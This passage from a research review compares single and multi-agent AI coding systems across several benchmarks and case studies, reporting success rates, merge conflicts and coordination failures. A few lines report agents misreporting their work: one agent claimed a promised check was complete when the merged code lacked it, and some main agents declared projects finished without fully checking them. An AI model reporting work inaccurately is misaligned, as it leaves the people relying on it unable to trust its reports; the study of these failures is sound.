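| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One agent, with the tests | 98% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, each with its own tests | 38% | – | 32% | – |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
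| Parallel, told the other's requirement, with messaging | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One after the other (A, then B) | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two turns each (A, B, A, B) | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% |

Working in parallel without contact cut Opus 4.8's joint success from 62% to 16% on contradictory tasks and from 86% to 57% on complementary ones. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance, although the complementary result is based on only 35 tasks.

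The single agent also scores only 62%, though this rises to 98% when it can run the tests as it works. Some of the hidden tests may check details that the requirements leave unclear, a problem OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. But this can't easily explain why parallel agents do so much worse, because every setting uses the same tests.

The results for the separate patches show where the drop comes from. On contradictory tasks, the unaware agents' patches for A passed their own tests 68% of the time, and those for B passed 92% of the time. At least one of the two passed in 98% of tasks. The share in which both passed alone is therefore

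68% + 92% − 98% = 62%

which is exactly the single agent's success rate. Between them, the two agents did their separate jobs as well as one agent did both. The merged code passed in only 16% of tasks, so essentially the whole loss came from joining the patches.

When each agent received its own tests, both patches passed alone in 49 of 50 tasks (98%), but the merged code passed in only 19 (38%). In at least 30 tasks, two patches that each fully met their own requirements combined into a program that didn't meet both sets. Improving the agents' own tests could not have prevented these failures, because the patches had already passed those tests.

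### What the failed runs had in common

Mediratta and colleagues read every failed run of Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel settings. In 92% of the single-agent failures, the cause was code that didn't do what the tests required, such as logic in the wrong function or a wrong return value.

The parallel failures looked different. Across all the parallel settings, both patches passed their own tests in 58% of the contradictory failures, but no merge of the two passed the joint tests. Git reported a conflict in 98% of these cases. In the other 42% of contradictory failures, at least one patch was wrong on its own.

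In the `isidentifier` task, one agent added a parameter to the old function, while the other rewrote the function without that parameter. Each patch passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict when merging them, and neither of the other merge rules produced working code.

On complementary tasks, 53% of the failures came after a successful merge. The two halves disagreed on a name, a signature or a data shape, like `load_orders` and `count_items`. These failures are more worrying in practice than merge conflicts, which stop the work until someone deals with them, because only an integration test would reveal the mismatch.

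Tasks can fail in ways their design doesn't suggest. In the Vuls task, the agent for B didn't know that another agent was handling the hardware, so it wrote that part too, and the overlapping code caused a merge conflict. When Mediratta and colleagues told the agents about each other, the merged code passed.

Better merging made little difference for Opus 4.8. On contradictory tasks with unaware agents, the success rate was 10% when both sets of edits were simply applied, 14% when Git merged them, and 16% when the language model merged them. For the open-weight setups, switching from Git to the language model roughly doubled the success rate, from 9% to 19%.

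However, that model has only about half a billion parameters. ParallACT has no setting in which a capable agent reads both requirements and both finished patches and then combines them. The merging agents in *The Specification Gap* suggest that this could work much better, at least if the agent knows what the finished program should do.

### Messages between the two agents

Telling Opus 4.8 that another agent was working in the same repository raised its success rate slightly, but the change could be due to chance. Letting the agents exchange messages through a shared file didn't help much more. The agents did best when each had its own inbox and they were asked to compare plans at set points. They then succeeded on 32% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, using 2.23 and 1.39 times as many tokens as the single agent, respectively.

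The 32% is only just significantly higher than the unaware agents' 16% (p = 0.04), and it is the best of several variants. For the open-weight setups, inboxes worked no better than the shared file, but messages brought a small, fairly consistent improvement over only knowing about the other agent.

The agents mostly wrote about the right things. In 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks, they discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59% they agreed on something concrete, such as a name or who would edit what. But they tended to check for messages only at the start and end of their work. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

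Agreeing on a design didn't reliably prevent failures either. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. Sometimes both agents edited the same function to implement the same design, and small differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order caused conflicts. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

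Success was much higher (56% and 83%) when each agent also received the other's requirement. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, the agents then put one of them in charge of the disputed code. Merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

Knowing each other's task may explain only part of the improvement, because this setting made other changes that may also have helped. The agents learned from the prompt that someone would merge their edits and that both requirements had to hold afterwards. The ordinary messaging prompts included neither fact. The agents also got a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a reply, which may have reduced the number of late or unread messages.

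In 15% of these conversations, one agent withdrew and the other implemented both requirements, which solves the problem by going back to a single agent.

### Taking turns

Running the agents one after the other was simpler and more effective than messaging. The agent for A finished, and the agent for B then started from the edited code. For Opus 4.8, this raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% while using almost the same number of tokens as parallel work. The open-weight setups reached 60%, the same as a single agent given both requirements. In the `isidentifier` task, the second agent could see the stricter rules and add its parameter to them.

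Giving each agent a second turn cost a lot more and didn't clearly help. Order mattered for the open-weight setups, whose success on contradictory tasks fell from 60% to 46% when B went first. Most of the loss was in requirement B. The final code passed B's tests in about 77% of runs when B went last but only 55% when B went first.

Mediratta and colleagues consider turn-taking impractical for large organisations, because a hundred agents would have to wait for each other. That is true if every agent has to finish before the next one starts. But agents could work in parallel, with whichever merges second revising its patch to fit the code already merged. ParallACT doesn't test that arrangement.

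When agents take turns, the second agent may also break working code by removing what the first one wrote. Mediratta and colleagues call a handover an "overwrite" if the next agent deletes at least half of the lines the previous agent just added. This happened in 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones. The first agent's requirement held in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. The measure compares text, so it also counts rewrites that keep the behaviour, but the difference in test results shows that many overwrites did damage.

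When agents could also see the history of who had changed what, overwrites rose from 15% of handovers to 30%. Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to make agents more careful with each other's work. In runs where each agent had two turns, the share in which an agent restored lines that the other had deleted rose from 15% to 39%. In the transcripts, agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own requirement and replaced them as failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

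The instructions may have encouraged this. They told the second agent to continue another agent's work in the repository, but didn't mention that the earlier edits served a different request or that those edits still had to work at the end. The second agent also had no tests for the first requirement. In a real project, the first agent would normally have added some to the repository.

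## Does communication between agents prevent the damage?

In ParallACT, messages between agents raised joint success only slightly. *CooperBench*, an earlier and larger benchmark, helps explain why. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library and each adds one feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers confirmed that a single program can contain both features, but their reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks.

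Each agent works in its own container, sees only its own feature and can't open its partner's code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. Agents therefore can't miss a message by forgetting to check for it, as they often did in ParallACT. When both agents finish, the grader merges their patches and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent works on both features.

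These are the results from the January 2026 version, as shares of all 652 tasks:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |
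| All five | 31.9% | 17.1% | 14.8 | 46% |

The paper reports this loss in several ways that are easy to confuse. It rounds the success rate of the GPT-5 and Claude pairs to 25% and calls this "around 50% lower" than one agent's, a relative drop that equals about 20 percentage points. An appendix puts the average relative loss at 41% because it weights each difficulty level equally, rather than each task. The abstract's average of 30% matches neither of the last two columns.

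### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

The researchers ran the pairs again without messages to see whether the messages had helped. The grader has three merge rules, starting with Git, and tries the next one only if the merged code fails the tests. ParallACT later borrowed these rules. The table shows the share of tasks that succeed after the first rule and after all three.

| Model | Git only, no messages | Git only, with messages | All steps, no messages | All steps, with messages |
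|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. With an ordinary Git merge, having fewer conflicts raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 points. But the later merge steps could have fixed most of the prevented conflicts anyway, so the final success rates barely differed, even though the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. A team that relies on Git alone would still benefit from the messages, at least with the two stronger models.

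Patches conflicted in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% of runs that didn't. This is only a correlation, and opening with a plan may be easier when two features barely overlap.

### Where to edit and what to build

Two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still disagree about what the code should do. *CooperBench* illustrates this with a task from Jinja, a library that fills in text templates. Jinja's `groupby` filter groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" fall into the same group. The other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same function signature.

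The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, almost all about files, line numbers and who would edit what. The second agent then reported a signature with `case_sensitive=True`, the opposite of what the first feature required. The first agent had mentioned the correct default, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

The instructions probably encouraged this focus on line numbers. The researchers told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, to name exact files and line ranges, and to "coordinate line-by-line", but didn't mention default values, data shapes or shared behaviour. They had added the rule about line numbers because vague messages kept leading to overlapping edits. The agents might have discussed behaviour more if asked to, but the experiment doesn't test this.

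The researchers also read 50 failed runs to work out why coordination had broken down. They assigned each run one of three causes:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the work complete, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had no way to verify the claim.
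- **Communication (26%).** The agents never shared the information they needed. For example, one asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

Fifty runs are too few to rank these causes with confidence, since the 95% interval for the 42% figure is about 29% to 56%. But in roughly three-quarters of the failures, an agent had sent the relevant information or made a promise, and the code didn't reflect it. More messages probably wouldn't have fixed those runs.

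### Three and four agents

*CooperBench* also includes a small test of larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks come from only three sets of features and are unusually easy, since even with the best models, pairs succeeded on only about a quarter of the full benchmark.

Some of the decline may also come from having more features that must pass, rather than from coordination, if each extra agent brings another feature. If each feature had an independent 83% chance of passing, two would both pass 69% of the time, all three 57% and all four 47%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination did get harder. A single agent with three or four features would have been a better comparison, but the test didn't include one.

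### Newer models and access to the partner's branch

A human programmer can usually look at a colleague's branch, but the agents in the January experiment could not. All five models also date from 2025. The CooperBench team has since released runs with GPT-5.5 in which the agents can use Git to fetch each other's work. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, report the scores, both for all 652 tasks and for the 469 that remained after they removed tasks with faulty tests or descriptions:

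| GPT-5.5 setup | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal agents with Git access | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead agent and a team member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

On the full benchmark, splitting the work between two equal agents now lowers the success rate by 5 points, a relative drop of 9%. That is far smaller than GPT-5's 42%, so working in pairs doesn't always halve success as it did in the January results. But the model and the access to Git changed together, so these results can't separate their effects. A newer model can still have a large gap. On a subset of 47 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 alone and 13 as a pair.

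Git access also created a new problem, in which agents produced identical patches. CooperBench (2026), the project's own report on the GPT-5.5 runs, puts their share at 32% and treats them as a sign of too much synchronising. Each agent pulls the other's branch, both end up with the code for one feature, and the other feature is lost. The lead agent avoided much of this loss by combining the work itself, but 87% of the lead team's remaining failures were partial or broken integrations.

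The audit shows that some failures had nothing to do with teamwork. In one task family, the description used the parameter name `compress`, but the tests used `compression`. Because CooperBench pairs every feature with every other feature in its set, that fault affected nine tasks. As in ParallACT, though, a single agent faces the same tests, so these faults don't explain the gap between single agents and teams.

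The October 2026 conference version of *CooperBench* adds a comparison with human teams, which the January version lacked. It reports that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Even if this comparison covered just ten tasks, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The human pairs failed only one task in ten, so dividing the work can't have hurt them much. The new version also separately examines the tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of the best models still failed about half of these, so weak coding doesn't explain the failures.

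### Agreements that software checks

Communication between agents can help a great deal if the right information arrives in time. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether agents adapt to an agreement they can't see between parts of a program. Every model failed every time without a notice about the agreement, but when given one, the frontier models always adapted and a small model did so 60% of the time. When agents edited at the same time, however, a system that only reacted to clashes sent its warning after the edit and did no better than no coordination.

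In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench researchers suggest contract-like agreements, ways to verify that agents keep them, and regular integration checks. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, built a system along these lines. It replaces free messages with structured records, and the software that runs the agents acts on those records. The main steps are:

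1. A leader agent divides the project into modules, notes which ones depend on each other, and assigns them to workers.
2. A worker publishes a contract for its module, listing the names, parameters and return values that others can rely on. The software turns this into stubs, which are placeholder functions that the other workers can import before the real code exists.
3. When the worker submits the module, a checker compares the code with the contract without running it, and rejects any mismatch it can prove.
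4. If the worker changes the contract, the software notifies everyone who has registered as depending on the changed part. They can't finish until they have read the new version.

Workers also record findings about the code, such as a function that returns `None` for an unknown user. The software shows each finding to any worker that opens the relevant file, so workers don't have to remember old messages.

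With a contract for `load_orders` in the shop example, the second agent would know whether to expect tuples or dictionaries before it wrote `count_items`. Unlike the conflict reports in *The Specification Gap*, a contract gives both agents the same answer in advance. The checker would still miss the outdated prices in the cache example, because it checks an interface's shape, not its behaviour. A worker is also only required to read a revised contract, so it may still fail to update its code.

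Xue and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks in which agents build a Python project from a written specification. They compared AECP with a single agent and two other kinds of team. In one, workers shared a workspace and could message each other freely. In the other, each worker had a separate workspace, and a manager ran tests before merging each result. All the teams had three workers and the same plan. The scores are average shares of tests passed, and those for the two other teams were calculated from AECP's reported relative gains over them.

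| Setup | Average over all models and benchmarks | Opus 4.8 on Doc2Repo | Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.1% | 71% | 65% |
| Team with free messages | about 40.6% | 52% | 51% |
| Team with a merging manager | about 48.0% | 68% | 66% |
| AECP | 52.1% | 70% | 68% |

AECP's reported 28.2% improvement over free messages is relative and amounts to about 11 percentage points. Much of that gap exists because the free-message team scored below a single agent. On average, AECP scored 5 points higher than a single agent and used 46% more tokens. With Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the comparison, AECP and the single agent scored within 3 points of each other on both benchmarks in the table, which is about the normal variation between runs.

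AECP appears to target a real problem, judging by the logs. In teams that used messages, rework on incompatible modules took up 22.2% of the tokens, based on a language model's labels of the runs. With AECP, the checker rejected 16% of submissions, and 54% of tasks had at least one rejection. Both figures come from Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo.

It is hard to tell which part of AECP raises the scores, because the controlled comparison with free messages adds the findings, the contracts and the checks at once. Xue and colleagues added the mechanisms in stages in another test, but they report the tokens saved at each stage, not the scores. The projects also start from an empty folder, so the results concern new parts that don't fit together, not damage to features that already worked.

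*Relic* tests enforcement more cleanly. After repeated problems, its agents propose team rules, such as requiring a review and up-to-date tests when an interface changes. Du and colleagues gave these rules to new teams. Teams with no inherited rules passed 25.4% of the test cases, teams that could only read the rules passed 34.6%, and teams whose software also enforced the same rules passed 41.2%. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points.

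Relic's score on CooperBench is harder to interpret. With Opus 4.6, Relic solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks left after the audit, more than any of the GPT-5.5 setups. But Du and colleagues did the audit alongside their own runs, and it removed 123 of Relic's failures and only 21 of its successes. On all 652 tasks, Relic solved 392 and the GPT-5.5 team with a lead solved 403, although 39 of Relic's tasks never received a verdict.

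It may be better to give small jobs to a single agent. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams help when a single agent struggles and do harm when it already performs well. AECP shows a similar pattern. With Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, a single agent scored highest on easy tasks, and AECP scored highest on hard ones. When Xue and colleagues let an Opus 4.8 leader choose the team size, it assigned only one worker to 39 of the 104 tasks. The average score stayed at 66%, and the work took 18.6% less time than with three workers on every task.

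## How do frameworks that divide a project among many agents fare when the parts are assembled?

The contracts in AECP revive an idea from the first multi-agent coding frameworks. Qian, Liu and colleagues released ChatDev in 2023, and Hong, Zhuge and colleagues released MetaGPT soon afterwards. Both frameworks imitate a software company. The user describes a program in a sentence or two, and language models with different job titles write it from scratch.

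In ChatDev, pairs of agents design, code and test software by talking to each other, and a reviewer comments on the programmer's code. MetaGPT relies more on documents. A "product manager" writes the requirements, an "architect" turns them into a list of files, data structures and function signatures, and "engineers" write code that matches the list.

The original evaluations barely tested whether the parts fitted together. Qian and colleagues checked whether the code still had unfinished placeholders, whether the program ran, and how similar the code was to the description. Hong and colleagues used two collections of single-function problems, which have no parts to join, and a set of small projects that people graded mainly on whether they ran. But a program can start normally and still crash when someone uses a particular feature, such as requesting an invoice. All the projects also started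 from scratch, so the agents had no existing behaviour to break.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues later identified 14 types of failure in records of runs from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the three groups these fall into. Some come from the design of the system, such as vague specifications or unclear roles. Others come from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting goals or different ideas of the shared state. The rest come from weak checks on the result.

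In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems on popular benchmarks, and put misalignment between agents at 36.9% in the data from Cemri and colleagues. Those runs also covered mathematics and general tasks, so the 36.9% doesn't measure how often modules fail to fit together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the full set of 1,642 runs.

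In an early version of the study, Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair the systems by refining the agents' roles and the order of work, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that this wasn't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone won't remove all these failures either. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the failure rates are out of date, but the newer experiments below still show all three kinds of failure.

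### A company pipeline and a shared workspace

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compares a ChatDev-style pipeline with agents that work at the same time in one folder. These agents see each other's files as they change. An agent can claim a file, and the software refuses the claim if another agent already holds that file. Agents can also post messages and look up who is working on what.

The main task was to use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files in about ten minutes. A language model rated the finished code from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later started each program and checked ten capabilities, such as creating an account or rejecting a transaction that doesn't balance. These checks covered slightly different sets of runs from the ratings.

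| Setup | Rated runs | Average rating | Working capabilities out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with AgentRoom | 14 | 0.669 | 5.06 |
| Two agents, shared folder and teamwork instructions | 7 | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| Two agents, shared folder only | 11 | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents, separate folders combined at the end | 12 | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| ChatDev-style pipeline | 6 | 0.333 | 1.46 |

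The original ChatDev works only with OpenAI's models and depends on unmaintained software, so Cho and Lee rebuilt its workflow for Claude. Seven of the 13 runs crashed before producing any code. In four of the other six, the agents left a one-file skeleton that still passed the starting template's only test, which requests the home page. None of the ten AgentRoom runs that Cho and Lee inspected by hand ended this way.

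With only six runs, the 95% interval for four out of six is wide, at about 22% to 96%. The rebuilt pipeline also has only three phases (requirements, design and implementation), while the original went on to review and test the code. A reviewer might well have noticed that most of the ledger was missing. The result is therefore weak evidence against ChatDev itself, but it does show that passing a trivial test proves little about a project.

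Combining separate folders went badly for a different reason. When both agents had written a file with the same name, Cho and Lee kept the later version, so the second agent's `server.ts`, the file that starts the server, silently replaced the first agent's. Every combined program started, but none of the other nine capabilities worked. Git would have reported a conflict, so this setup exaggerates the danger of working separately.

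Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination matters more than parallel work or automatic merging. Their capability check supports this only weakly. Agents with a shared folder and no coordination tools did almost as well as agents with the full system (4.91 against 5.06), and the gain in rating from adding the tools is too uncertain to rule out zero.

Having two agents may also help simply because one can carry on if the other gives up. Across three models, single agents abandoned the ledger task in 32% of runs and pairs in 5%. If each agent gave up independently 32% of the time, both would do so in about 10% of runs. With only 55 runs by pairs, the observed 5% isn't clearly lower than that. The average rating fell as teams grew, from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four.

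Agents often ignored the claims, apparently without doing harm. In 26 of 65 runs, they changed at least one file that nobody had claimed, and those runs scored slightly higher than the others. In one run, a faulty web address pattern was blocking all the tests, and an agent fixed it by editing a line in a teammate's file, which a strict lock would have prevented.

The shared folder merges simultaneous edits automatically, character by character, so neither agent loses its text. But if two agents write incompatible versions of a function, both versions survive and the program breaks. In a Rust version of the ledger task, one pair defined the same four data types slightly differently in two files. Cho and Lee left this run out of the average as a "coordination artifact". Including it would have lowered the pairs' average from 0.740 to 0.708, just below the single agents' 0.714. The samples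 are too small for the difference to mean much, but a comparison of teams with single agents should count this sort of failure.

Separate copies can work well if someone checks the merge. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system that scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy and 55.5% when they didn't, while a single agent scored 57.2%. They also note that long thinking times make clashes like the renamed `find_price` more likely, because other agents can change a file while one is still working from the old version. With separate copies, the mismatch still occurs, but the system has a chance to catch it at the merge.

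### Sub-agents in current coding tools

Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code no longer need a fixed company structure, because a main agent can decide during the work whether to start sub-agents and what to assign them. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 354 tasks in each tool, once with this feature and once without it, making 2,124 runs in total. Codex used GPT-5.4, Claude Code used Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code used Kimi K3. The prompts and time limits were the same in both modes.

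On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using sub-agents left Codex's resolve rate unchanged at 71% but lowered Claude Code's from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%. Most of these tasks need only a small patch, so there is little work to divide, and setting up sub-agents takes time the agent could have spent on the fix.

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the new failures were regressions, but the average test scores offer some evidence. A typical SWE-bench task has far more regression tests than target tests, so a patch that only fails to fix the bug should fail very few tests. With sub-agents, Kimi Code resolved 18 fewer tasks, and its average share of passing tests fell by 15.3 points. If all the lost tests came from those 18 tasks, they lost about 85% of their tests on average. That looks more like code that wouldn't load, or runs that left nothing to grade, than scattered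 damage to old features. The same calculation for Claude Code gives about 50%.

The other four benchmarks involve much larger jobs. In RepoZero, agents port code to another language. In NL2Repo, they write a repository from a description, and in ProgramBench, they rebuild a command-line program. LoopsBench has the longest tasks and consists of a series of interdependent pieces of work. The table shows the average share of tests passed, without and then with sub-agents.

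| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 89.6% → 89.0% | 90.6% → 78.7% | 93.4% → 78.1% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 71.2% → 70.9% | 64.9% → 41.5% | 66.7% → 65.5% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 86.2% → 88.8% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 87.9% → 81.3% |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 53.5% → 58.3% | 1.8% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 52.1% → 58.1% | 45.8% → 48.7% | 62.5% → 66.6% |

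Sub-agents raised the average for all three tools on LoopsBench, by 4.3 points overall. With sub-agents, Claude Code completed six of the 28 tasks instead of two, Codex completed one more, and Kimi Code completed the same number. Li and colleagues find that sub-agents help more as projects get larger. The trend is plausible but depends heavily on a few results. Claude Code accounts for almost all of the loss on RepoZero, and Codex accounts for all of the overall gain on ProgramBench.

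The tools used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents, and the average run took longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. Codex resolved nine SWE-bench tasks only with sub-agents and nine others only without them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the two modes have different strengths, but they ran each task only once per mode, and two runs in the same mode might differ just as much.

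### A project that ran out of time

One ProgramBench task was to rebuild `seqtk`, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. Kimi Code had the documentation and a working copy of the program to compare against. Its main agent began sensibly by writing the parts every command would need, including a reader for sequence files and a dispatcher that passes each request to the right command.

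Seventeen and a half minutes into a 40-minute run, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents. It told each sub-agent which files to write and how to use the shared code, and asked each to compare its output with the original program's. All 20 started within 11 seconds.

The main agent then waited for all 20 sub-agents to finish. It had assumed that they had two hours, although the entire task had only 40 minutes. Two reported back, after 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the main agent did nothing with their results while it waited for the others. The deadline cut off the remaining 18, five of which had already written their source files.

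The main agent never reached the integration and final tests it had planned. The submitted program built successfully, but some commands were missing. For example, the sub-agent responsible for `seq` hadn't written the code for it, so a test that called `seq` returned "unrecognized command". The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

The division of work and the shared interface were reasonable. If the main agent had collected the finished commands at, say, 30 minutes, it could have tested the combined program and written some of the missing commands itself. The result of 92 out of 440 (21%) is good for Kimi Code, which averaged less than 2% on ProgramBench with or without sub-agents.

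### What the failure counts include

Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled and compared each with the matching run without them. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs.

| Problem | Instances |
|---|---|
| Agents wrote to the same or related files at the same time | 213 |
| The main agent started too many sub-agents or divided the work unevenly | 166 |
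| Work started, stopped or joined the project at the wrong time | 166 |
| Agents interfered with each other's temporary files or tools | 54 |
| A sub-agent didn't receive all the requirements for its part | 23 |
| The main agent declared the project finished without fully checking it | 18 |
| Agents wrote related parts without an interface contract | 5 |
| Other problems | 159 |

These counts include problems that did not cause a task to fail. In one of the 213 cases of simultaneous writing, Codex's main agent had already built and checked a program when a sub-agent replaced two of its files with a different design. The main agent noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the result passed the official test. In 120 of the 213 cases, agents overwrote the files they were supposed to deliver.

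The third row includes seven cases in which agents merged more work after the final check. This is rare, but it means the user gets a different version from the one that passed the tests. The main agent can prevent this by stopping all other edits before the last test run or by repeating the tests after every merge.

Simultaneous writing accounted for 62.9% of Codex's problems. For Claude Code, the largest share (39.8%) came from poor division of the work, often because investigations used up the time for writing code. In one ProgramBench task, some of its sub-agents studied ten areas of a program's behaviour while others criticised the findings. This continued until the deadline, when the main agent had only an incomplete program that wouldn't build.

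### Why missing contracts are rare here

Only five of the 804 instances involve a missing interface contract. In ParallACT, about half of the failures on complementary tasks came from halves that merged without conflicts but didn't work together. The two figures measure different things, and several differences between the experiments help explain the gap.

In the tools that Li and colleagues tested, a single main agent plans the whole project, including the purpose of each part. It can therefore write the shared code before dividing the rest, as it did for `seqtk`. ParallACT's two agents received independent requests, and in most settings neither was given the other's. ParallACT also selected tasks whose two halves depend on each other, while many of the sub-agents in Li and colleagues' study only investigated or reviewed code.

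The sub-agents often share a folder too, so they can read each other's work. This prevents some mismatches but lets agents overwrite files, which is the most common problem in the table.

Many runs also ended with too little built to show whether the parts would work together. In 128 instances, sub-agents stopped before they had finished, and in 154 the main agent started so many sub-agents that they exhausted the time or token budget. Some mismatches may also be counted under other failure categories, because a sub-agent with an incomplete brief can easily choose the wrong data shape.

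Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild `python-fsutil`, a library for handling files, is the best example of a missing contract. One sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a whole number, while the sub-agent writing the tests expected text such as `"755"`. Other tests assumed different function signatures. The first test run on the combined code had nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests. It could do this because it still had time and knew what the library was for. ParallACT merged its parallel agents' work automatically, with no comparable final step.

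Sub-agents can also expose a wrong assumption before it affects more of the code. In a LoopsBench cryptography task, a sub-agent worked out a mathematical detail while the main agent was still writing the wider program. The main agent used the finding to correct its code and passed every check, which it failed to do when working alone. This helps only if the sub-agent's results arrive early enough for the main agent to use them.

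### Sixteen agents build a compiler

Benchmark runs last minutes or hours, while some companies have let teams of agents build software for days. The companies' own accounts of this work mostly lack controlled comparisons, but they cover larger projects than any of the benchmarks do.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler in two weeks. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

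The agents in Carlini's setup had no manager and did not message each other. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked in its own copy of the repository, merged the others' changes into it and pushed the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

Regressions proved harder. Near the end of the project, Claude frequently broke existing functions when it added new ones. Carlini responded with a CI pipeline and stricter rules to keep new commits from breaking existing code. But Carlini reports that new features and bug fixes still frequently broke things during attempts to remove the compiler's last limitations. CI can keep a patch that breaks existing code out of the shared codebase, but an agent still has to find one that adds the feature without breaking anything. Carlini gives no regression rates, so it is unclear how much the pipeline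 helped.

To save time, agents could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell when its own work had broken something. If an agent breaks one test, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Across 16 agents with independent samples, the chance that at least one sample includes it is about 81%, but the faulty code may already be in the shared version by the time another agent runs that test.

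The Linux kernel caused a different problem. Agents could work on separate failures in a test suite with hundreds of them, but compiling the kernel was a single test that either passed or failed, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further rounds could narrow it down. This allowed different agents to work on different bugs.

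Even after this, some pairs of files failed when Claude's compiler handled both, though each file worked separately. Carlini had to search for these pairs specifically, because checking files one at a time would have missed them. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of files.

### A browser and a database

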